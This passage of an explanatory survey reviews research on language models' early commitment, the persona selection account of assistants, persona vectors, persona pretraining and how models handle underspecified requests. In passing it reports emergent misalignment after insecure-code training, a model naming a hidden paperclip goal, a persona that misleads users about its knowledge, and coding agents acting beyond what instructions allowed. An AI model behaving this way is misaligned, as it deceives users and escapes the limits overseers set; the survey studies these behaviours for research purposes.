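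G. and Lindsey ran some of these experiments only on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and all the models they tested were well behind the best available in 2026. They used short, simple prompts and did not test models working through long tasks, in which a model's own text alternates with documents and the output of other programs.

### Phrases that recur across responses

An older study, *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024), found patterns that run through a whole response. It drew 100 responses to each of 80 prompts from Llama 2 models before and after RLHF. Nucleus sampling, with a cumulative probability cutoff of 90% for the RLHF model and 70% for the base model, gave the two about the same variety of short phrases. Even so, the RLHF model's responses shared much longer passages. On average, 60% of its responses to a prompt contained the same run of ten words or word pieces,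 and a quarter shared a run of 25, about the length of a sentence.

To compare the order of the passages, Li and colleagues aligned the 100 responses with a program that biologists use to align genetic sequences. They looked for anchor spans, which they defined as stretches of at least 30 characters that occurred at the same place in at least 20% of the responses. When asked for the differences between Python and JavaScript, the RLHF model wrote the same anchor spans in the same order in nearly every response, with varying text between them. The base model's responses had no such shared sequence. The RLHF model's responses overlapped most near the beginning and the end, so responses that diverged in the middle became similar again.

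The paper calls this an implicit blueprint and suggests that it helps a model write long, coherent answers, because a model can plan only if its later output is predictable. But shared phrases do not require a plan. A model that gives each token in a ten-token phrase a probability of 95% when it reaches that token will complete the phrase 60% of the time ($0.95^{10}=0.60$), even if it represents nothing beyond the next token. The RLHF models came close to that confidence on their own text, giving their top token a probability of nearly 90% on average, while the base models stayed well below 70%.

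### A verdict before it is readable

*When Does a Language Model Commit?* applied its test for early commitment to Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion weights. One task was to decide whether the sum of four numbers is even. The model had to fill in a five-line template with two partial sums, the total, the word "even" or "odd", and finally "Verdict: yes" or "Verdict: no". At each token before the verdict, the experimenters computed

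$$\delta=\log P(\text{yes})-\log P(\text{no})$$

where each probability is that of the model writing the corresponding verdict from its current state. They dated the commitment to the first point at which $\delta$ favoured the eventual answer by at least 2, or about 88% to 12%, and never changed sides afterwards.

In the main versions of the task, this happened on average 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict. A replication with stricter templates gave 3.5 to 13.7 tokens, so the size of the lead depends heavily on the format. The line before the verdict already contains the word "even" or "odd", so any reader can infer the verdict from it. A lead of about four tokens, as in the three replications that used sums, could therefore be little more than the gap between that word and the verdict.

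The preference also changed sides before it settled, about four times per response in the basic version of the sum task. The experimenters tried a simple rule that treated the model as committed once $\delta$ was strong and had kept its sign for three tokens. On the sum tasks, the rule predicted the eventual answer only 51% to 52% of the time. The model's early leanings were nearly useless for predicting its answer there, probably because it had not yet worked out the total. On a different task, comparing two sums to see whether one was larger, the rule was right 95% of the time.

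The model got 16% of those comparisons wrong, and in eight of the ten wrong responses it had committed to the wrong answer an average of 19 tokens in advance. $\delta$ therefore follows what the model is going to write, whether or not it is correct. Every question had one correct answer and the program used greedy decoding, so these results concern when the model settles on the result of a calculation, and don't show when it chooses between acceptable answers such as pizza and sushi.

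### Predictable answers and internal causes

A reader could predict most of those verdicts by simple addition from the prompt, without looking inside the network, so their predictability alone is not evidence of what the model represents. Researchers look for a representation by training a probe, a simple formula that estimates a quantity from the network's internal state. Li and colleagues trained probes to predict the tokens one to three places beyond the next one. The probes did better on an RLHF model's text than on a base model's, but the RLHF model's text is also easier to predict. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, probes trained and tested on the same version of a task recovered $\delta$ with correlations of about 0.95. The correlation fell to about 0.4 on a reworded prompt that the probe had not seen.

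A probe can make accurate predictions from information that the network does not use. To test for this, the experimenters pushed the internal state in the direction that the probe associated with yes or no. The strongest push moved $\delta$ by 0.115 on average, while the typical distance to the tipping point was about 2.6. It changed the favoured answer in 1.6% of cases, and in a small test it changed none of the written verdicts. Intervening on the attention heads that best predicted $\delta$ moved it no more than intervening on randomly chosen heads.

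G. and Lindsey found a similar split within one model. The assistant's internal state contained clear patterns for the entropy of its next prediction and the surprise of the last token, but only the surprise pattern had much effect on the output. Pushing the state along the entropy pattern, over a range of 0.93 nats, changed the actual entropy by only 0.04 nats in chat. Pushing it along the surprise pattern changed entropy by about the expected amount.

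In a convincing test with the food prompt, researchers would find the part of the model's state that represents pizza before the reply begins, change only that part to sushi, and get a reply about sushi. The cache experiment replaced the whole question and measured a later judgement about the answer, not the choice of food. The closest thing to early commitment on an open choice may be in a 2025 case study cited by G. and Lindsey, where Claude settled on the last word of a line of rhymed verse before writing the words leading up to it.

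## The assistant's character as an open choice

A polite shop assistant would answer the food prompt differently from a sarcastic robot in a film. Pretraining text contains both kinds of speaker and many others, so a base model could continue a line labelled "Assistant:" in many voices. Some of the assistant's traits are many-answer cases, because people who help others may or may not make jokes. Other traits are closer to no-answer cases, because little text outside fiction shows how an AI system should respond to news that its developer will switch it off.

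Example conversations narrow the choice. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe an early method in which developers, without any fine-tuning, placed fourteen conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question, which made another helpful reply the likely continuation. Suppose a base model initially assigns a probability of 50% to an honest helper, 30% to a flatterer and 20% to an uncooperative speaker. The first two would each have a 90% chance of writing each helpful reply, and the third a 30% chance. After fourteen replies, the odds of the honest helper over the uncooperative speaker rise by a factor of $3^{14}$, or about 4.8 million. The odds of the honest helper over the flatterer stay at 5 to 3, and only an example in which the honest answer disappoints the user could change them.

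### One predictor and many characters

janus's *Simulators* (2022), an essay from shortly before the release of ChatGPT, asks what kind of thing a purely predictive model is. It distinguishes the simulator, which is the trained network, from the simulacra, which are the characters and scenes in the text that the network generates. janus compares the network to the laws of physics. If one student passes a test and another fails it, nobody concludes that the laws of physics both know and don't know the material, although both students obey them. In the same way, a wrong answer from one simulated character says little about what another prompt could produce.

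janus argues against describing the network as an agent whose goal is to predict text well. Such an agent would try to make its future text easier to predict. But during pretraining the network never writes text whose consequences anyone scores, so nothing rewards it for doing so. The essay also proposes a "prediction orthogonality thesis": a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals, at any level of skill up to the limit of the model's own ability. Better prediction doesn't require better characters, since a good predictor of chess games also has to predict the blunders of weak players.

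On this view, a base model has learned a definite rule that leaves the character open, much like a rule that outputs "pizza" 30% of the time. A character can last for one response and disappear when the scene changes. *Simulators* applies this description only to the extent that a network has learned the predictive objective, and it raises two problems without solving them. The first is that a few pages of text leave most facts about their writer undetermined. The second, the no-answer case, is that several "laws of physics" might predict the training text equally well but make different predictions elsewhere. Calling the network a simulator doesn't settle which law it has learned.

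### A character with no original

nostalgebraist (2025), in *the void*, starts from a similar account of prediction and applies it to the helpful AI assistant. When a network predicts a forum post, it can draw on signs of a real writer with a job and opinions. When developers first asked networks to predict a helpful AI assistant, the training data contained no such assistant. The developer's instructions at the start of the chat, and training to be helpful, honest and harmless, constrained the character only lightly. The title refers to what was left out.

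According to nostalgebraist, some of the assistant's missing character is filled in later. People write about assistants and publish the assistants' outputs, and the next base model learns from this text what an AI assistant is like. A no-answer case can then become a many-answer case, with some of the answers coming from accidents of earlier models. If the first popular assistant happened to apologise constantly, later base models would give apologetic assistants a high probability, whether or not any developer wanted that.

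Stories about AI could also fill in parts of the assistant's character that post-training leaves open. Marks and colleagues started a reply by Claude Opus 4 with an unfinished private thought about not revealing its secret goal, and the model completed it by naming the goal as making paperclips. A machine that makes endless paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training rewarded this goal. The goal therefore probably came from such writing, but the test doesn't show that the assistant had it beforehand, because the opening forced the model to supply some secret goal.

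People disagree about how much this text matters. evhub, commenting on nostalgebraist's essay, agreed with nearly all of it but disagreed that discussing possible future problems with AI has a substantial effect. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues (2026) in which adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pretraining data made the finished assistant behave worse, while adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better. The experiment shows that deliberately adding such text has an effect, but it doesn't measure how large the effect of ordinary discussion on the web is.

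### Selecting and refining a persona

Marks and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, combine these ideas in the persona selection model. It makes two claims, which they say are not original to them. The first is that a network learns during pretraining to simulate many personas, based on real people, fictional characters and AI systems. The second is that post-training elicits one of these personas, which they call the Assistant, and refines its traits. The Assistant is a character, distinct from the network that simulates it and from the product that people use. If the persona selection model is right, knowing the Assistant's traits should be enough to predict much of what the product does.

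A stricter version of the idea treats fine-tuning as conditioning. If $z$ is a possible character and the fine-tuning data $D$ contain prompts $x_i$ with replies $y_i$, the character's new probability is

$$p(z\mid D)\propto p(z)\prod_i p(y_i\mid x_i,z)$$

This is the same kind of update that settled the author's nationality in the spelling example. The evidence here is a set of training examples rather than a word in the text, and it affects every later conversation instead of a single response.

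The formula offers an explanation for emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. In the best-known case, researchers trained a model to write unrequested insecure code, and it began to express a wish to harm people. Suppose the starting probabilities are 95% for a careful assistant, which writes such code 0.1% of the time; 4% for a careless one, which does so 20% of the time; and 1% for a malicious one, which does so 50% of the time. After two such examples, the probability is 61% for the malicious character, 39% for the careless one and almost zero for the careful one.

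If the user asks for insecure code, perhaps for a security class, all three characters might supply it 90% of the time, so the examples would not change how probable each character is. Marks and colleagues report that adding such a request to the training prompts prevents the broad misalignment, although the code is the same. They also cite an experiment without demonstrations, in which researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. The model then answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin.

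A persona can also blend traits badly. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 first answered no, then corrected itself to yes. Marks and colleagues' best guess is that the network had learned both that the Assistant answers no to simple yes-or-no questions about sums and that it is knowledgeable, but failed to combine the two. A network switching between two characters would have given a firm no in some conversations and a firm yes in others.

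#### Doubts about conditioning

Marks and colleagues think the strict version is probably too strong, because conditioning only reweights characters that the network can already simulate and so cannot explain anything entirely new. They cite one study in which language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in pretraining data, but another in which small pretrained models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch during fine-tuning. Comparisons of networks before and after post-training also show a few internal features that exist only afterwards, under 1% of the total in one study. Many of these concern refusals, false information or the chat format.

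Marks and colleagues still expect training to reuse personas where it can. Nearly all post-training examples are conversations with replies that a helpful person could have written, so adapting an existing character should be easier than building a new source of behaviour. Reinforcement learning can create new behaviour from scratch when no suitable persona exists, as it did for programs that learned Go without human games. They think much larger post-training runs might make the persona account less complete, though they had not noticed it becoming a worse guide during 2025.

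The formula has another weakness when the examples fit two characters equally well. It would keep the odds of the honest helper to the flatterer at 5 to 3, but a real training run may settle on one of them without evidence favoring it, as in the example of the cow in the desert.

### The coin-flip test

If post-training only changed how a network writes the Assistant's lines, its predictions for other speakers should not change. Marks and colleagues tested this with text in the user's turn. The user offers two tasks, says a coin will decide between them, and flips it. The text stops just before the result. In one example, heads meant calculating a probability with two dice, one of Claude Sonnet 4.5's most preferred tasks in Anthropic's earlier tests, and tails meant helping to harm many people, one of its least preferred.

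Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Counting only those two answers, heads had a share of about 99%, and the entropy was 0.06 nats, compared with 0.69 for a fair coin. The experimenters then paired each of five preferred tasks with each of five dispreferred ones and tested every pair with both assignments of heads and tails, for 50 variants. Across these variants, the assistant put substantially more probability on the preferred outcome, while its base model typically stayed near 50%. Because the sides were swapped, a simple habit of saying "heads" can't explain the result.

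This is a commitment across responses on a question where the text calls for an even mixture, and it appears in the user's voice. Marks and colleagues describe three explanations:

- The network itself may have acquired preferences that match the Assistant's. They call the general idea of a network with its own goals behind the character the "shoggoth" view, after a fictional monster.
- The network may have learned to predict stories in which events go the way the Assistant would prefer.
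- The Assistant's traits may leak into other speakers, while the network has no goals of its own. This fits what they call the "operating system" view, in which the network only runs the characters.

If most of the dispreferred tasks were harmful requests like the one in the example, another explanation is that post-training may simply have made the network avoid text that leads towards harmful content. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject when given the start of a dangerous set of instructions, even though the text was not a chat. Using the coin flip to decide between two harmless tasks, one preferred and one not, would help distinguish a general preference from this avoidance.

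Other text that models write outside the chat format looks much more like a base model's output. Given a request for a poem about cats with no chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 treated the request as a line in a computer file and continued the file. Marks and colleagues take such behaviour as evidence against a strong shoggoth view, since a network with its own settled goals might be expected to show them outside the chat format too.

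### Trait directions early in pretraining

The persona account also predicts that a base model already represents the traits that post-training later uses. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) looked for four traits in 17 versions of OLMo-3-7B saved at different points in pretraining: evil, sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right), impoliteness and humour.

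A base model doesn't reliably follow an instruction to be evil, so they used descriptions of a character called Alex. One description said that Alex intends harm and another that he is harmless, and the model continued the story. A second model kept only the coherent continuations that showed the intended trait. The persona vector for trait $\tau$ is the difference between the average internal states in the two sets, $v_\tau=\bar h_\tau^{+}-\bar h_\tau^{-}$. To test it, they added it to the internal state $h$ while a model was writing:

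$$h\leftarrow h+c\,\mu\,\frac{v_\tau}{\lVert v_\tau\rVert}$$

Here $\mu$ is the typical size of the internal state and $c$ sets the strength of the push. If the model's text then shows more of the trait, the direction affects behaviour and is not just a pattern that a probe can read.

Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The model had to write coherent stories before anyone could extract a vector, so the representations may have formed earlier. The effect of the evil vector levelled off after about 12 billion tokens, while the humour vector had barely begun to work by the end of pretraining.

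Vectors from early checkpoints also changed the behaviour of the finished assistant. The earliest ones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final pretraining vectors. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity near 0, so the early vectors were related to the final ones but far from identical. During post-training, SFT weakened only the impoliteness vector. DPO removed much of the effect of the evil and sycophancy vectors, and reinforcement learning reduced it only slightly more. A second model, Apertus-8B, gave qualitatively similar results.

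Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training elicits personas and does not install them. The evidence that it elicits them is good, since the finished assistant still responds to directions that existed almost from the start of training. But the study covered only four traits, all chosen in advance, so it would not have detected a new disposition. Marks and colleagues raise a similar concern about interpretability research in general, that features left over from pretraining may be easier to understand, and so easier to find, than features that post-training creates.

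### Writing the character into pretraining

If the assistant's character depends on the personas in the pretraining data, developers could add the persona they want to that data. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, did this with short first-person reflections on web documents. They wrote a constitution, a list of values for the assistant, and gave it to another language model. For each chosen document, that model read the text up to a random point and wrote a reflection on it in the assistant's voice, citing articles of the constitution. In training, a special token marked the change of speaker.

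The reflections averaged 53 tokens and were added to about 51 million documents, roughly a tenth of the collection, but made up only about 0.55% of the training tokens. Half of the annotated text came from documents that a classifier had flagged as harmful, and half from a random sample of harmless ones. The network learned from the reflections with the ordinary prediction loss, as it did from everything else.

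The main experiment trained models with 3 billion weights on 500 billion tokens, in five versions:

- a plain model without reflections
- a model that skipped the loss on harmful documents
- a model with reflections from the start
- a model with the same reflections only in the last stage of pretraining
- a model with reflections both from the start and again in the last stage.

All five then received the same SFT on 300,000 conversations, in which the replies expressed the same persona.

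The first test had 678 four-option questions about what the constitution recommends. The second used two-option moral dilemmas for AI systems, such as whether to hide faked results in a drug trial so that patients can still get the drug. The experimenters compared the probabilities the models assigned to the options, because models this small often hedged or refused when they wrote freely. The table shows by how many percentage points the model with reflections from the start beat two of the others. It also includes a smaller experiment, with 1.7 billion weights and 100 billion tokens.

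| Test | Compared with | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding risky choices | Plain model | 2 | 18 |
| Avoiding risky choices | Reflections at the end only | 4 | 19 |
| Hard constitution questions | Plain model | 6 | 18 |
| Hard constitution questions | Reflections at the end only | 7 | 14 |

At the larger size, the two versions with reflections from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the other three ranked learning and creativity highest. Reflections at the end were enough to make a model resist attempts to talk it into harmful answers. However, the plain model made the fewest bad choices on dilemmas about resisting human correction.

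#### A character that appears after fine-tuning

Before SFT, the reflections made little visible difference. The model with reflections from the start scored 52.1% on the constitution questions and the plain model 49.3%, a gap that could easily be chance. After SFT, the scores were 66.7% and 55.2%. The gap in risky choices grew from 2.8 to 18.2 points. Because the two stages used different prompts, only the gaps between models can be compared across them.

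Minder and colleagues call this persona binding, meaning that pretraining supplies the character and SFT attaches it to the assistant's role. On the dilemmas, the advantage depended on SFT replies written in the same persona, and it did not appear with ordinary replies to the same prompts. In another test, they removed every SFT example that cited certain articles of the constitution. The model with reflections from the start still cited the missing articles at 21% of its usual rate on average, so the assistant was using something the model had learned only in pretraining. The plain model never cited them because it had never seen them.

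The paper's results support the claim that SFT on replies in the new persona had a larger effect on models that had been exposed to the character earlier. But the same fine-tuning also improved the plain model on all three kinds of test, although that model had never been trained on a reflection. The results therefore don't support the paper's stronger conclusion that post-training cannot install values that pretraining did not teach.

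The paper's margins of error also don't account for variation between training seeds. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* found that pretraining runs with the same loss can generalise very differently after fine-tuning, so repeated runs would make the result much more convincing.

### Telling selection from new learning

Selection and new learning can produce the same replies on the training prompts. Marks and colleagues give an example with two personas: Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the network to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn a dishonest Alice who pretends not to know, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches to Bob, no character is lying, but the product still misleads its users.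 Marks and colleagues call a mechanism that chooses between characters a router, and it could pursue an aim that none of the characters has.

Follow-up questions might distinguish the two cases. If the network has switched to Bob, it should also be unable, in the same reply, to answer a question about an unrelated 2022 event, whereas a dishonest Alice would answer it. Researchers could also look for internal signs of deception, which should be present only for Alice.

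The persona-pretraining experiment allows a similar check. Its tests before SFT presented the questions as plain text, which may not have elicited the character. If the character already existed, placing the special marker after each question should make the base model express the character's values. If the marker made no difference, the reflections more likely prepared the network to learn those values quickly during SFT.

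How far a trained behaviour spreads is also evidence. Selection predicts that traits which go together in human writing will arrive together, and the results on insecure code fit this well. New learning could produce combinations that few writers have portrayed. Marks and colleagues mention some that developers may want, such as comfort with having no lasting memory or with working alongside many copies of oneself. Selection would explain less if post-training could create these as easily and broadly as it creates politeness, and more if they took many more examples to create or disappeared in unfamiliar situations.

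At present, reuse of existing personas explains more of the evidence than learning from scratch does. It explains why training on insecure code also leads to hostile talk, why the same training code has a different effect when the request changes, and why trait directions last from early pretraining to the finished assistant. The coin-flip result is harder to explain this way, because post-training changed predictions for a speaker who was not the Assistant. Even if the Assistant's traits leaked into other speakers, that would involve more than selecting a character for one role.

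None of these experiments tests reinforcement learning that uses about as much computing power as pretraining, where new learning seems most likely. Minder and colleagues used only SFT after pretraining. They note that some laboratories already run reinforcement learning at that scale, and they list whether their persona would survive it as an open problem.

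## Asking, assuming or offering several answers

Even an assistant with a settled character receives requests that leave something out. In an example from *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a user asks a trip adviser for a seven-day trip to China in July without mentioning a budget or whether they need a visa. The assistant could ask about the budget, assume a moderate one with or without saying so, or offer both a cheap plan and an expensive one. It could also refuse or hedge, and *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites research that found chat systems doing both.

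### When a question is worth asking

A question is worth asking if it costs the user less than the mistakes it prevents. Suppose the assistant's best guess is right with probability $p$, a mistake costs the user $W$ minutes and answering a question costs $c$ minutes. Asking is then better than guessing silently when

$$(1-p)\,W>c$$

If the assistant states its assumption, the user spends a little time $s$ reading it but can correct a mistake early, which takes less time, $w$, than correcting it later. The user's expected time is then $s+(1-p)w$.

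The table compares three invented requests, counting one minute for the user to answer a question and 0.1 minutes to read a stated assumption. A wrong guess about a hotel budget wastes 20 minutes if the user notices it late and 2 minutes if the assistant stated the budget it assumed. An unwelcome food suggestion wastes half a minute whether or not the assistant states its assumption. Deleting the wrong database wastes 3,000 minutes, and stating the assumption doesn't help because the data is gone by the time anyone reads it.

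| Request | Chance the guess is right | Assume silently | Assume and say so | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan a trip, no budget given | 80% | 4 min | 0.5 min | 1 min |
| Suggest a food | 80% | 0.1 min | 0.2 min | 1 min |
| Delete the old test databases | 99% | 30 min | 30.1 min | 1 min |

Offering several answers makes sense when each is quick to read. A user can read the names of three foods in a few seconds, but reading three full itineraries could take longer than answering a clarifying question.

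The calculation only helps if the assistant's estimate of $p$ is about right. An assistant that is 80% reliable on hotel budgets but treats itself as 99% reliable will expect guessing to waste 0.2 minutes on average instead of 4, and won't ask. This overconfidence is a real risk, since OpenAI found that post-training made GPT-4's confidence a worse guide to its accuracy. Asking also delays the work by far more than a minute if the user has left an agent working overnight and only sees the question in the morning.

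### How often models guess, and how steady the guesses are

Yang and colleagues measured how well models meet requirements missing from the prompt. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: giving travel advice, explaining code and writing product descriptions. Each prompt included ten of the requirements, and automatic checks tested the output against all 20. They tested GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and o3-mini, which are all older than today's assistants.

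In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9% for conditional ones, such as warning about the weather when it matters. On average, models met a requirement 22.6% less often when it was left out. The researchers' list of requirements determined which guesses counted as correct, and it included any requirement that at least one of three annotators thought important.

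The guesses were also unstable. Models' rates of meeting unstated requirements varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt as their rates for stated ones. When a model was replaced with a newer version, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly double the share for stated ones. One update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim. A model can therefore have a very steady default across responses, and the next version can have a different default for the same prompt.

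Stating every requirement can also make models less likely to meet each one. Models met a single stated requirement 98.7% of the time on average, but with 19 in one prompt, GPT-4o's average fell to 85.0% and Llama's to 79.7%. Yang and colleagues used an automatic search to choose which requirements to state. It left out many that the model already met by default, which raised average accuracy by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%.

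#### Coding agents

A wrong guess matters more when the system can act on it. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave harmless but incomplete instructions to Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, three agents that can run commands and change live systems. They tested five combinations of agent and model, looking for actions that went beyond what the instruction allowed. They conclude that missing information mostly makes these agents guess, and that unfinished tasks are the smaller problem.

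*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agents gain from asking clarifying questions. Its 100 tasks came from real software jobs on the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. An agent received an incomplete request, could ask a simulated client any number of questions, and then built the software without further help. A task counted as solved only if the software passed every test.

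GPT-5.6 Luna passed 6% of the tasks when it could not contact the client, 49% after asking questions and 75% when it had the full requirements from the start. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the figures were 5%, 39% and 71%. The best of the nine models, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67% after asking.

Some of the missing details, such as a program's exact input format, may have been impossible to guess, which would make the scores without questions especially low. Even after asking, agents across the nine models misunderstood between 2.8% and 6.4% of the requirements that the client had fully explained.

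The instructions told the agents to clarify critical details, so these results don't show how often an agent would ask unprompted. *ClarEval* (2026) has a similar limit. It takes programming problems and removes the goal, removes a premise or introduces an ambiguous term, and in one setting it collects a single response made up of clarifying questions. The guessing that Ji and colleagues observed is better evidence about unprompted behaviour, although all their tasks involved running and maintaining software.

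#### OpenAI's rule

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company expects a model acting as an agent to fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. This fits the table above, where a deleted database is harder to put right than a wrong hotel budget.

Earlier editions emphasized conversation more. OpenAI (2024) made clarifying questions part of the default style in interactive chats, but called for only the requested content when a developer turned the interactive setting off. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists a later guideline to "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate".

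### Why rewarding single answers teaches guessing

Verifiable rewards usually give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so if a model has a 10% chance of being right, guessing scores 0.1 on average and answering "I don't know" scores 0. A clarifying question also scores 0, unless the developer has built a simulated user to answer it and lets the model continue.

A penalty for mistakes changes this. If a wrong answer costs $\kappa$ and declining to answer earns 0, the expected reward for answering is $p-\kappa(1-p)$, which is above zero only when

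$$p>\frac{\kappa}{1+\kappa}$$

Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) use this threshold in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* to decide when a model should answer. With $\kappa=9$, the model should answer only when it is at least 90% sure. It should always answer with $\kappa=0$, the usual setting.

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, describe another correction, which Damani and colleagues had introduced in 2025. The model writes an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. Its reward is

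$$R=\mathbf 1_{\text{correct}}-\big(q-\mathbf 1_{\text{correct}}\big)^2$$

where $\mathbf 1_{\text{correct}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the average reward is highest at $q=p$, where it equals $p^2$. The model therefore does best by choosing its most probable answer and stating its confidence honestly. For an answer with a 10% chance of being right, a stated confidence of 10% earns 0.01 on average, while a stated 90% loses 0.63.

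Puri and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. On medical diagnosis, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy fell from 0.34 with the ordinary reward to 0.02. On programming problems, it barely changed, from 0.56 to 0.53. Since $p^2$ is never below zero, the trained model still answers every time. But a user who sees an accurate confidence of 10% knows not to rely on the answer, and a developer can program the system to ask a question whenever the confidence is that low.

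### Several answers in one response

The simplest way to get several answers is to ask for them. *Verbalized Sampling* adds an instruction such as "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities" to an ordinary prompt. The user can read the whole list, or a program can draw one answer from it. The method requires no training and works on models available only through a website or an API.

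In the paper's example, five requests for a joke about coffee all produced the same joke, in which the coffee "got mugged", while one request for five jokes with their probabilities produced five different ones. The explanation is that a model asked for one joke can settle on the most typical one, but even the most typical list of five contains several different jokes. With the same total number of responses, this method made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct prompting did. It recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity, and diversity increased more in more capable models.

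Quality falls if the prompt asks for too many answers at once, so the experiments asked for about five at a time and repeated the request. The model writes the percentages as text, and they may differ from its actual probabilities of giving each answer. A varied list also doesn't rule out commitment across responses, because a model could write the same five jokes for every user.

#### Training on the whole list

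Puri and colleagues score a whole list instead of each answer separately, so the reward can favour variety. The prompt asks for $K$ distinct answers, and the model reasons about the possibilities once before writing them all. The reward is the number of answers that belong to the accepted set $\mathcal Y^*$:

$$R=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbf 1[a_i\in\mathcal Y^*]$$

An additional reward for correct formatting discourages the model from repeating an answer. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having appendicitis, a 30% chance of having a kidney stone and a 20% chance of having something else. A model that may give only one answer should always name appendicitis. If it may give two, it should add the kidney stone, which raises its expected reward from 0.5 to 0.8.

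The paper's version for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, is titled *Escaping the Mode*. The table compares three separate answers from a model trained in the usual way with one list of three answers from a model trained on lists. Each trivia question had one right answer, but the researchers had removed some of the text needed to find it.

| Task | Training | Correct answers per set | Accuracy of one chosen answer | Tokens per set |
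|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | Single answers | 0.62 | 50% | 1,191 |
| Medical diagnosis | Lists | 0.79 | 42% | 677 |
| Trivia with missing text | Single answers | 0.17 | 19% | 1,466 |
| Trivia with missing text | Lists | 0.27 | 19% | 544 |
| Programming | Single answers | 0.98 | 29% | 512 |
| Programming | Lists | 1.35 | 49% | 235 |

On diagnosis, the lists contained more correct answers than the three separate answers did, but the first answer on a list was right less often than a randomly chosen separate answer. Asking the single-answer model for a list also raised its diagnosis score from 0.62 to 0.67, so training accounts for most of the gain but not all of it. Lists needed fewer tokens because the model wrote out its reasoning once instead of three times.

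The programming result may overstate the variety, because two programs counted as different if their syntax differed. In the paper's example, the first and third programs both turn two numbers into text and compare the lengths. The third differs only in storing the text in a variable first.

Puri and colleagues also trained a version that gives a confidence for each answer. On diagnosis, its confidence that a list contained a correct answer was close to how often it did, but on the trivia questions it was far too high. The model's three confidences tended to add up to 100% there, although the right answer was on the list less than 30% of the time.

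### Different answers in separate responses

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model to give one answer per response. The number in a line such as "You are role 3", placed before the user's request, controls which kind of answer the model gives. In training, the model answers each prompt under six roles, and a reward model scores the answers for quality.

Only answers above a minimum quality can earn a reward for being different. To set this minimum for each prompt, the researchers score five answers from the untrained model and compute

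$$\tau=s_{\min}+\alpha\,(s_{\max}-\bar s)$$

where $s_{\min}$, $s_{\max}$ and $\bar s$ are the lowest, highest and average scores, and $\alpha$ sets how strict the test is. An answer that passes earns more the further its meaning is from the most similar of the other five. If five roles name the same book and the sixth names another, the five earn nothing for diversity. An average distance would still have rewarded them a little for differing from the sixth.

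The paper's title refers to a test in which Qwen3-8B, after training, gave 40 different answers to 100 requests for a shade of blue, more than twice as many as before. Across four open-ended tasks, diversity, measured as the average difference in meaning between answers, rose from 0.164 to 0.419 when the model answered without written reasoning. Diversity rose much less on a task that asked for ideas for future scientific papers, from 0.155 to 0.176, and quality fell slightly. With written reasoning, diversity on one creative-writing test rose from 0.258 to 0.800, but quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39.

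The paper's book example shows how such numbers can mislead. When asked for a well-received book that often appears in top lists, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. The trained model named six different books, but four of them were *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. Some of these are less obvious answers to the question, and their similar titles suggest that the roles produced variety partly by changing a few words in a title.

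If the developer leaves out the role line, the model gives its standard single answer. In this mode, average accuracy on seven general tests rose from 62.9% to 73.2%, mostly because of two tests on which the original model had done badly. With written reasoning, it rose only from 75.8% to 76.8%. Getting varied answers requires generating one full response per role, whereas a model trained on lists reasons once for the whole list.

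### Returning a set when trained copies disagree

All three methods so far encourage varied answers whether or not the model is unsure. Manchingal and colleagues' method returns several answers only when models trained on the same data disagree. They train five adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, for one model, using the same examples but different settings and random seeds. For a new question, the model with each adapter assigns a probability to every candidate answer. The lowest and highest of the five probabilities become that answer's lower and upper probability.

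The system rules out an answer if its upper probability is below another answer's lower probability. If only one answer remains, the system commits to it. Otherwise, it returns all the remaining answers. If the adapters give A between 60% and 80% and B between 15% and 35%, the system answers A. If A's range is 40% to 80% and B's is 15% to 55%, it returns both. For open-ended questions, the system first groups answers that mean the same thing.

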